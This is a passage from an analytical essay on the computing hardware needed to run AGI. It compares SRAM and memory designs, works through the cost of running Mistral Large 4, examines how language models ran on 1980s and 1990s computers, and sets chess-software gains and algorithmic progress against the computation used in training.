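The most direct way to shorten the distance between memory and arithmetic is to build the memory into the processor, using SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of space. A chip from Groq has only 230 MB of SRAM but reads it at 8e13 bytes a second, four times Rubin's bandwidth. Patel and Singh report that running a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of these chips, which together produce 300 tokens a second for each user, about ten times as many as an H100 does.

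Cerebras makes a single processor out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM that it can read at 2.1e16 bytes a second. Byrnes's original 10 GB would fit on one wafer, which could read all of it two million times a second. Storing the 1e14 bytes from the synapse count would take nearly 2,300 wafers, or more than 400,000 Groq chips.

Ma and Patterson think SRAM alone is not enough, because language models soon outgrew it and both Cerebras and Groq had to add external memory. Buyers evidently still want SRAM's speed. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, and it now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras.

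Another approach moves some of the arithmetic to the memory. Putting small processors inside the memory chips gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor can reach only 32 to 64 MB, so programmers have to cut a model into tiny pieces that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson prefer to stack separate processor and memory chips, which gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt and allows pieces about a thousand times larger. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, so the processor may have to run slowly, but that hardly matters for a program that does little arithmetic per byte.

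High-bandwidth flash would help most with capacity, since a stack would hold about ten times as much as HBM at a similar read speed. It suits parameters that never change, but it can be rewritten only a limited number of times, which would be a serious drawback for a brain-like system that learned all the time.

The brain goes further than any of these designs because it has no separate memory. Neuromorphic chips imitate this. Cannell expects them to be the next phase of computing, but Patel and Singh judge that they aren't ready for production at the scale of the largest models.

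### The memory shortage

Meanwhile, memory has become scarce. The International Energy Agency, in an analysis that Patel and Singh cite, says the HBM shortage began in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Ma and Patterson add that prices of all kinds of memory and storage surged in 2026 because demand was higher than manufacturers had expected.

A memory shortage makes each copy of a program more expensive but doesn't change whether it can run. How much more expensive depends on which estimate of the brain's memory is right. An AGI that needed 10 or even 100 GB would fit in the memory of a single Rubin chip. If it needed 1e14 bytes (100 TB), memory would be most of the cost. A 100-megawatt data centre built to NVIDIA's specification would have enough 16-bit arithmetic for 1.6 million programs of 1e14 FLOP/s each, but its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would hold only 120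 separate sets of 1e14 bytes.

Ma and Patterson believe the older pattern will return in the long run, with ordinary memory getting cheaper and HBM more expensive. That would favour programs that need a lot of memory but can work with slow access to it, which is how the brain seems to use its synapses.

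## What today's most general AI systems need to run

Brain-based estimates of the hardware AGI would need vary very widely, but existing software is much easier to measure. The most general programs so far are language models, and anyone with a copy of one can count its parameters and time it. These measurements show how much hardware a wide range of intellectual work already needs, though not what every possible AGI would need.

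### The arithmetic in a token

A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. With 50 billion active parameters, that is 1e11 FLOP per token, so reading a 75,000-word novel (100,000 tokens) takes 1e16 FLOP. An H100 at full speed would do this in ten seconds.

The model also has to relate each new token to the text before it. This step, called attention, takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. The size of the key-value cache gives an estimate of how much, because in the original design each number in the cache is used in one multiplication and one addition per new token. The 618 GB cache for 128,000 tokens in a model with GPT-3's design holds 3.1e11 numbers, so attention takes 6.2e11 FLOP per token, more than the 3.5e11 for the parameters. With 2,000 tokens of earlier text, attention adds about 3% to the arithmetic for the parameters.

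The rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter is accurate for short texts but underestimates the computation needed for very long ones. Newer designs reduce the extra computation, for example by having the model attend to only part of the earlier text.

### One model worked through

Mistral Large 4 is a good example because its maker has published its parameters. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion of them, 52 billion of which are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model contains 128 sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only four, plus one that all tokens share.

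Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second for one user, about 17 times the speed of speech, and stores each parameter in one byte. It needs:

| Resource | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.2e12 FLOP/s | 0.005 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.6e12 bytes/s | 0.8 |
| Memory capacity | 1.05e12 bytes | 14 |

The user needs only half a percent of one chip's arithmetic capacity but 14 chips to hold the parameters, and more if a long conversation requires a large cache. Fewer of the newer chips are needed. Four Rubin chips can hold the model at one byte per parameter. A version compressed to 4 bits takes up about 610 GB, and Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral specifies four Blackwell chips (B200 or B300) for it.

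Renting 14 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $28 an hour. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens written, so an hour of continuous writing at 50 tokens a second costs 38 cents. At that price, an operator would have to serve at least 74 users at once to cover the rent. Keeping the chips fully busy would take far more users, because each expert handles only one token in 32. If a chip needs about 300 tokens per pass to make good use of each parameter it fetches, the whole model needs almost 10,000 tokens per pass.

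A company can sell below cost for a while, so the price alone doesn't prove that the model is cheap to run, but the electricity figures support that conclusion. For Mistral's previous large model, NVIDIA claims more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with each user getting 40 tokens a second. That is 8 watts per user, less than half of what a brain uses. This wattage is based on the chip maker's own claim, and long conversations would raise it.

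The 5.2e12 FLOP/s the model needs is also low compared with the brain estimates, at about half the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. At 1e15 FLOP/s, his overall figure, the same model could generate nearly 10,000 tokens a second.

### The models whose sizes are secret

Developers of the most capable models don't publish the models' sizes. Epoch AI's table of leading closed models from 2023 to August 2025 gives a size only for GPT-4, which it lists at 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never confirmed that number.

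Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the best substitute for closed ones. Since January 2026 the most capable open models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Lautier ranks Mistral Large 4 fifth among open models on a widely used index of general intelligence. Its hardware requirements are therefore evidence of what it takes to run a model with the abilities closed models had some months earlier, and the leading closed models may need several times as much hardware.

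### What reasoning and agents add

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the cost of each token. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and the user pays for every token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

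If a model the size of Mistral Large 4 had written those tokens, it would have needed about 4.5e18 FLOP, which is 75 minutes of work for one H100 at full speed. But writing them one after another at 50 tokens a second would have taken ten days. The speed at which a machine can generate a single stream of tokens therefore limits long reasoning well before the total supply of arithmetic does. Working on many problems at once shortens the total time, but it doesn't speed up a single long chain of thought.

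Agents add a further cost. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its history grows with each action, and the operator charges for the history every time the model consults it. Mistral charges 7 cents per million tokens for text that is already in its cache. Consider an agent that has a history of 100,000 tokens and writes 500 tokens before each action:

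- Each step costs 0.7 cents for the history and 0.1 cents for the new text.
- At 50 tokens a second, a step takes ten seconds, so there are up to 360 steps an hour.
- The agent costs about $2.90 an hour, nearly all of it for the history.

A team of eight such agents would cost about $23 an hour, close to the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set as the limit for an affordable AGI. Even a hundred agents writing at once would use only about half of an H100's FLOP/s, plus the computation needed for attention. But each agent needs its own cache, and Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to affect this kind of long-history work most and to raise the price of the best models.

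Some tasks have cost far more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether the cost will stay high

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the cost of long outputs will be a lasting burden. Much of the recent progress in AI came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer spreads the one-time cost of training over all users, but longer outputs raise the cost of every use.

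Ord also argues that developers can't easily avoid this by training more. He cites two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much computation while it answered raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the larger gain through training alone would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

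Epoch AI accepts that hard new tasks often need long outputs but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the graphs, and they have few points for estimating a slope. In a smaller study of training methods, one method's scores improved more than twice as steeply as another's, so the ratio may have changed a lot since o1.

The more important objection is that Ord looks at models that were the best available at their release. Once a model can do something, developers find cheaper ways to do it. They train smaller models to imitate the large one's reasoning, teach models to reason more briefly, and move to better chips. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens in December 2025 to match the score that had taken o4-mini 43 million eight months earlier. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that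 the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year. At the tenfold rate, a job that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for both sides in the same data. For April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated what each model cost to run on a standard test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price then available. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using models that were the cheapest or best when they were released.

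| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics, mock exams) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is based on only 13 price records, and its interval includes no fall in costs at all. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. That trend is also uncertain, since the sample has only five to seven record-setting models per test.

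The price of computation can fall while the cost of achieving a record score rises. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test, and models under a fixed price limit had stopped improving much. That share was much smaller for mathematics and software.

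Ord is therefore right about the newest abilities, and Epoch AI about older ones. If the first AGI cost 1,000 times too much to use, and costs kept falling five- to tenfold a year, it would become affordable in three to four and a half years. But the trend may not last that long. Epoch AI warns that models below a certain size probably can't work well as general agents, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle. Such small models also do disproportionately well on standard tests, so the tests may exaggerate the fall in cost.

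Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, where competition keeps prices close to the cost of the hardware. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by an estimated 1.4-fold yearly gain from cheaper hardware leaves a little over threefold a year from better models and better ways of running them. If that rate held for three years, the same chip could do about 30 times as much work of a given quality.

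Bills can also rise for the harmless reason that models are taking on bigger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Its comparison is based on tests by METR, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. On tasks that leading models complete successfully in half of attempts, the models cost about 3% as much as the human labour, and Redwood finds that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

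A success rate of 50% makes the saving smaller than it looks, because someone has to find out which results are wrong. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, it costs three times as much as running the model. An employer would still pay much less than for a person to do the whole job, provided the mistakes are easy to spot.

### From the data centre to a gaming card

Falling costs also mean that smaller machines can provide the same abilities. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

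EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters that LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, against 75% for OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier. GPT-4, supposedly more than 50 times as large as EXAONE, scored 31% in 2023, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Compressed to 4 bits each, EXAONE's parameters take up 16 GB, which fits easily on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory.

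A small model can match a larger one's score on one test without matching its overall ability. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real delay before small models catch up may be longer. In Epoch AI's table, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, it scored 52% and o1-mini 74%. A model of this size may be able to reason through a science question but be too small to store everything else it would need to know.

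The data also end in August 2025. Since then, much of the competition has moved to long agent tasks, which need memory for the agent's history as well as for the model's parameters. It is unknown whether models that run on a gaming card are still only a year behind on those tasks.

One household computer is barely enough to run the largest open models. Lautier notes that the official 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 doesn't fit on any Mac, even one with 512 GB of memory. Other developers have compressed the model to around 2 bits per parameter, or 302 to 378 GB, which would fit on a 512 GB Mac. Nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses when compressed this much.

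### If these systems are AGI, and if they are not

If Chen and colleagues are right that current language models are already AGI, the hardware that runs those models answers the question for a single copy, without any estimate of the brain's computation. Their essay appeared in early 2026, and open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so open models had probably caught up with the models it discussed by late 2026. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each can hold a model the size of Mistral Large 4. The H100 dates from 2022, so hardware good enough for AGI would have been on sale for about four years.

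Results since then have strengthened their position. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs it. In September, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text.

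The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which seems reasonable, since working out the rules of a small game is a long way from learning a profession. OpenAI's own account is also modest in places. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but people still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

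Lasting learning from experience is the ability most often said to be missing from today's systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for it. A language model's parameters stay the same however long it works, so it doesn't get better at a job over months as a new employee does. Anything it picks up while working is lost once it drops out of the text the model can process at once. How much hardware it would take to fix this depends on the method.

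The method that needs the least extra computation is for the model to keep written notes and read them when it needs them. The only extra computation is then for reading, which takes 1e11 FLOP per token for a model like Mistral's. The gap between Astra's two scores shows that the software around a model can make a large difference, at least over the course of a game. But many skills are hard to write down, and a person who had to consult a manual at every step would not count as having learned the job.

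Alternatively, the model could change its parameters as it works. Learning roughly triples the arithmetic, which would bring one worker to 1.6e13 FLOP/s, still less than 2% of what an H100 can do. But workers could no longer share one set of parameters, so each would need its own 14 H100s to hold them in memory. That would raise the cost per worker from 38 cents an hour to at least $28, and current training methods would need extra memory. An operator could avoid most of the increase if the changes fitted into a small set of additional parameters and workers still shared the rest, but nobody has shown that years of experience would fit.

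Lasting learning may also need a mechanism that nobody has invented, in which case the computation it would require can't be calculated. If the mechanism multiplied the arithmetic by 100, one worker would still need only about half an H100's FLOP/s. With a 10,000-fold increase, the worker would need 52 H100s at full speed, which would cost about $100 an hour.

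## Whether computers of past decades could have run it

Machines that can run a large open model have been on sale since 2022. Some of the best-known people in the field thought that much older computers would be enough for AGI and that only the program was missing. Nobody can fully test that claim without an AGI, but hobbyists have run small versions of today's software on old machines, and researchers have measured how far improvements in software reduce the hardware needed.

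### The missing program

Turing (1950) called the problem of building a machine that could pass his conversation test "mainly one of programming", but he thought the computers of his day had too little storage. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 1e10 to 1e15 bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of that storage held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 1e9 bits (125 MB) to do well in the test, at least against a blind man. Engineers in 1950 could build a store of about 1e7 bits, and Turing expected them to achieve the hundredfold increase.

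Alan Turing thought in 1950 that machines were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This comparison leaves out the number of parts working at once. The brain's neurons all work simultaneously, while a computer of 1950 did one operation at a time, so a thousandfold advantage per part made up for little of the difference.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made the stronger claim in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". That means the computers of about 1977, the time of the Cray-1 and of laboratory machines that did 1e6 instructions a second. He had held similar views for decades. Moravec, his former student, remembers him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

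McCarthy presented this as his opinion and gave no calculation. He based it on the belief that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms the task requires. Chess programs, for example, made up for this lack of understanding by examining enormous numbers of positions.

The argument assumes that people need little computation to think. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 operations a second, a program that needs that many may be no less efficient than a person. McCarthy's other example was Go, which programs still played very badly in 2007. Within ten years they were beating the best human players, but they used large neural networks and more computation.

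### What a PDP-10 could not do

Moravec came to the opposite view in the early 1970s while working on stereo vision, in which a program compares two images to judge how far away things are. His laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even a simple version in real time and had far too little memory. He concluded that it was even further from being able to do the work of the whole nervous system.

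Moravec later estimated the retina's processing at 1e9 instructions a second. By that estimate, the PDP-10, at 1e6 instructions a second, would have needed 17 minutes to process what the retina handles in one second. He recalls that robots began to succeed in the 1990s at tasks such as driving long distances, as the computers available to robotics approached 1e8 instructions a second.

This is good evidence that slow computers held back robotics. It is weaker evidence that they held back AGI, because most intellectual work doesn't require real-time vision, and blind people do plenty of such work. A program that took 100 seconds to process one picture couldn't drive a car, but it could read a chart in a report.

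### A 286 and a home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has gone further than McCarthy. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence and speed for a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

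One objection is that a 286 can't keep up with a video camera. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels a second. A typical 286 ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and took at least two cycles per instruction, so it couldn't carry out even one instruction per pixel. Yudkowsky could avoid the problem by using smaller pictures or none.

The memory objection is harder to avoid. A 286 can address at most 16 MB. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out the rest as needed. He originally estimated that a brain stores 10 GB, about 600 times as much. Turing's lower figure of 125 MB wouldn't fit either.

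A home computer from 1995 was much faster than a 286 but usually came with only 8 or 16 MB of memory. Its owner could have added more, and a hard disk could have held several hundred megabytes, though reading from the disk would have been very slow for the processor.

A true minimum is also more likely to be found for memory than for processing speed, because a better algorithm can often shorten a long calculation, but no program can store a billion bits of unrelated facts in less than a billion bits. Yudkowsky's claim about the 286 might be refutable if somebody could show how many such facts a person needs for intellectual work, but so far there are only guesses like Byrnes's.

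### Language models on old computers

Several people have run language models on computers from the 1980s and 1990s. The best-measured case is described in EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*. EXO Labs, whose software runs models on everyday devices, bought a Pentium II computer with 128 MB of memory for £119 and adapted a 700-line program to run on it. Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives the processor's speed as 350 megahertz.

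| Computer | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 (1982), unmodified | 25,000 | 0.02 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 260,000 | 39 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 15 million | 1.0 |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 1 billion | 0.009 (estimate) |
| Athlon (1999), 1 GHz | 50 million | 1.3 |

The 260,000-parameter model is about 4 million times smaller than Mistral Large 4 and writes very simple children's stories. It has also run on a 1998 iMac with 32 MB of memory, according to *TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3*, and on a Commodore 64 with 2 MB of extra memory, according to Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025).

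The Commodore 64 in the table had no extra memory. As adunk reports in *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, the computer's model fits on a floppy disk and takes about a minute to produce each token. It writes broken sentences. One reader of the project's announcement, *Soul Player C64* (adunk, 2026), commented that a simple table of which words tend to follow which would probably predict text better. SupraLabs quotes the Athlon's owner, who found the 50-million-parameter model "somewhat silly and inconsistent".

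The speed given for the billion-parameter model on the Pentium II is an estimate, because the model doesn't fit in the computer's memory. EXO Labs timed a piece that did fit and added the time needed to read the rest from disk. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take about four hours.

A 1980s computer can perform the operations of a modern language model, and a good home computer of the late 1990s could have used one to produce readable text. But the models that run at a reasonable speed on these machines are far too small to do intellectual work.

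### A current model on four old machines

A large open model like Mistral's takes about 1e11 FLOP per token and 1 TB of memory. The next table compares four old machines with those requirements. The supercomputer and graphics card speeds are rounded published figures. The home computer's speed comes from EXO Labs' measurements, which imply that the Pentium II did 2e7 to 3e7 useful FLOP/s. A 1995 computer with a 100-megahertz processor might have done 1e7. The last column counts only arithmetic, as if each machine had enough memory.

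| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory | Does 1 TB fit? | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 supercomputer, 1985 | 1.9e9 | 2 GB | No, 500 times too big | 53 |
| Home computer, 1995 | 1e7 | 16 MB | No, about 60,000 times too big | 10,000 |
| ASCI Red supercomputer, 1997 | 1.1e12 | 0.6 TB | No, 1.7 times too big | 0.09 |
| GeForce GTX 480 graphics card, 2010 | 1.3e12 | 1.5 GB | No, about 670 times too big | 0.08 |

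Speech runs at one token every 0.33 seconds. The home computer is 30,000 times too slow for that, and the Cray-2 is 160 times too slow. The Cray-2 was roughly ten times as fast as the best machine of 1977, so if today's open models are close to the most efficient way to do their work, McCarthy was wrong that computers of that year were fast enough.

ASCI Red, which the US government built to simulate nuclear weapons, was fast enough to run Mistral's model, but it would have had slightly too little memory for the 4-bit version, which takes up about 610 GB. After a 1999 upgrade roughly doubled its speed and memory, it could have held the model at one byte per parameter and produced perhaps 20 tokens a second, or fewer after accounting for the time its thousands of processors spent exchanging data. Japan's Earth Simulator of 2002 had about 10 TB of memory and 3.6e13 FLOP/s, comfortably more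 than the model needs.

By about 2000, the fastest supercomputers could therefore have run a model as capable as a leading open model of 2026, but its output would have been extremely expensive. ASCI Red cost around $50 million, and even after its upgrade it would have produced tokens only as fast as eight people talking.

The graphics card from 2010 was slightly faster than the original ASCI Red and cost about $500, but it had only 1/400 of the memory. If its owner had kept the model on a 1 TB hard disk, which was easy to buy by then, reading the 50 GB of active parameters for one token at 100 MB a second would have taken more than eight minutes. The arithmetic would have taken less than a tenth of a second. Holding the model in graphics memory would have required about 670 cards, which would have cost about $330,000.

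Smaller models could have run on earlier computers. Hunyuan 4B, which did well on graduate-level science questions, takes up 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter and needs about 8e9 FLOP per token. The Cray-2 of 1985 would have had barely enough memory for the parameters and none left for the conversation. It would have taken four seconds per token, or about 12 hours for a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long.

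### Better chess on less hardware

Better software could reduce these requirements further. It has made a large difference in chess, where ratings make the effect easy to measure. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Garry Kasparov did when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine, rather than running it on old computers. He then simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and some older programs. He used old speed tests to convert the number of positions into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and then into the approximate year when a home computer could have examined that many. He puts the error in the computing speeds at perhaps 20%.

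At its 2019 speed of about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish had a rating of around 3,400. Its rating fell below 3,000 with a few thousand MIPS, and to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A 100-megahertz 486, a home computer processor from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS, so with the right program, a desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that the better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power.

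The saving compared with Deep Blue itself is even greater. By Moravec's rating, Deep Blue was about 40,000 times as fast as the 486, though the work of special chess chips can't be converted exactly into ordinary instructions. If Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brainpower, as Moravec supposed, scaling up from the 486 would give only about 2e9 instructions a second for the whole brain, far below Moravec's own estimate.

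In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the opposite experiment, playing Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, on a modern processor against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. To play as well as Stockfish, Rebel had to examine 800 times as many positions per move. Its rating was 2,415 on a home computer from 1994, and modern hardware raised that by 274 points. Better software accounted for the other 77% of the gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one.

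Hardware's share was larger over shorter periods, about half for a gap of ten years, because each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the last. An old program soon stops gaining much from a faster computer, while a new program can use the extra speed better.

Better software also helps less on very slow machines. In Hippke's results, the gap between old and new programs narrows in the era of the 386, the 486's predecessor, because a slow enough computer can't do much with any program. He expects future programs to add little on a 486 and guesses that the total saving will stay below a factor of a thousand. That would be enough to run some of today's supercomputer programs on a desktop, but not on a computer from the 1970s.

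### Why chess may be a special case

A chess program needs very little memory. Hippke found that the amount a program uses while searching changes its rating by only a few points. Databases that give the right move in every position with seven or fewer pieces take up 140 TB but add only about 50 points. A program that does a person's job has to know about products, laws, customers and many other things, so its designer can't save memory so easily.

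Given a tenth of the time, a chess program like Stockfish still works, but it examines fewer positions and plays a little worse. A language model, by contrast, can't run at a useful speed on a machine without room for its parameters. Hippke found that a neural-network chess program needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old computer. He warns that some networks wouldn't run on such machines at all, and that other problems may also have a minimum requirement. For example, he writes that nobody could run a self-driving car on an Atari, however good the program.

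Chess programmers can also compare two versions of a program overnight by having them play thousands of games. It is much harder to tell whether a change has made a program slightly better at running a business.

### How fast language models need less

Language models have improved faster than chess programs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and compared large and small models within three families from Meta to estimate how much ability extra training computation adds. They attributed the remaining improvement to better methods.

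The central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year, but the range runs from no fall to a factor of fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Meta models, because the newest family implies much faster progress than the older two.

These figures are for training, and the saving in running a model is probably smaller. The arithmetic for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads, and developers usually increase both in the same proportion. A model that takes a sixth of the training arithmetic therefore has about 1/2.4 of the parameters (the square root of six is about 2.4), and needs about 1/2.4 of the arithmetic to run per token. A 2.4-fold yearly saving is not far from the result in *The Price of Progress*, which found that the cost of running open models fell a little over threefold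 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

If memory requirements also fell threefold a year, a program with the abilities of Mistral's model would shrink from 1 TB to 10 GB in about four years. In about ten, it would fit into the 16 MB of a 1995 home computer, much sooner than Yudkowsky's hundred years. The trend seems likely to slow down before then, because the program would have to fit nearly all its knowledge into less space than a few photographs take up.

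There is also evidence that the gains are much smaller for small models. An earlier study estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to a factor of about 76.

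Most of the missing gains seem to appear only at large scale. The biggest improvement was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from all sources. The move to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For the smallest training runs, the gain over the decade may have been only about twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware.

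The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. But a well-equipped home computer of the mid-1990s could not have held a model much larger than that, so the small-scale results are the relevant ones here. They suggest that ten years of better methods improved models of that size much less than they improved very large ones.

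The experiments don't settle the matter, because their small models also had little training. An old computer could run a small model that a modern data centre had trained with far more text and computation than is usual for its size. Developers already train models of a few billion parameters this way, but it is unclear how small a model can be before the method stops working. Nobody has yet produced a model of 16 or even 100 MB that can do a useful range of intellectual work.

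## Why creating the software takes more computing than running it

To train a neural network, a developer runs it on a huge number of examples and adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch. Carlsmith's report mentions that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go against itself during training. Someone with the finished program only has to run it for the game they want to play.

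A machine that can run an AGI may be far too slow to create one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3e23 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is three times as many as running the model takes. One H100 chip at 40% utilisation would need 25 years to do that much arithmetic. At the same utilisation, it could do the arithmetic to run the finished model at more than 1,000 tokens a second, though holding the parameters in memory takes five H100s.

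One way to express the difference is to divide the arithmetic for training by the arithmetic for a year of use at human speed. For a language model the number of parameters cancels out:

> ratio = 3 × tokens in training ÷ tokens in a year of use

At 3 tokens a second, the speed of speech, a model running for a year processes about 95 million tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 9,500 times as much computing as running it for a year at that speed. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of nearly 500,000.

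### Twenty, or several hundred million

Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, because a brain uses roughly the same amount every year. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he contrasts this ratio with a figure of "several hundred million" from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

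Karnofsky's estimate draws indirectly on language models, though Byrnes thought he had extrapolated from them. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 1e30 FLOP to train and 1e14 FLOP/s to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy of the AI for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He based both figures on a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

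Cotra expected the amount of training data to grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. A model ten times as big would then take ten times as much computing to run but nearly a hundred times as much to train. She estimated that GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, counting a lifetime as the billion seconds (32 years) it takes to reach peak productivity. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Karnofsky's figures imply 10 million lifetimes, so his ratio describes a future system that learns from far more data than any model of 2020 did.

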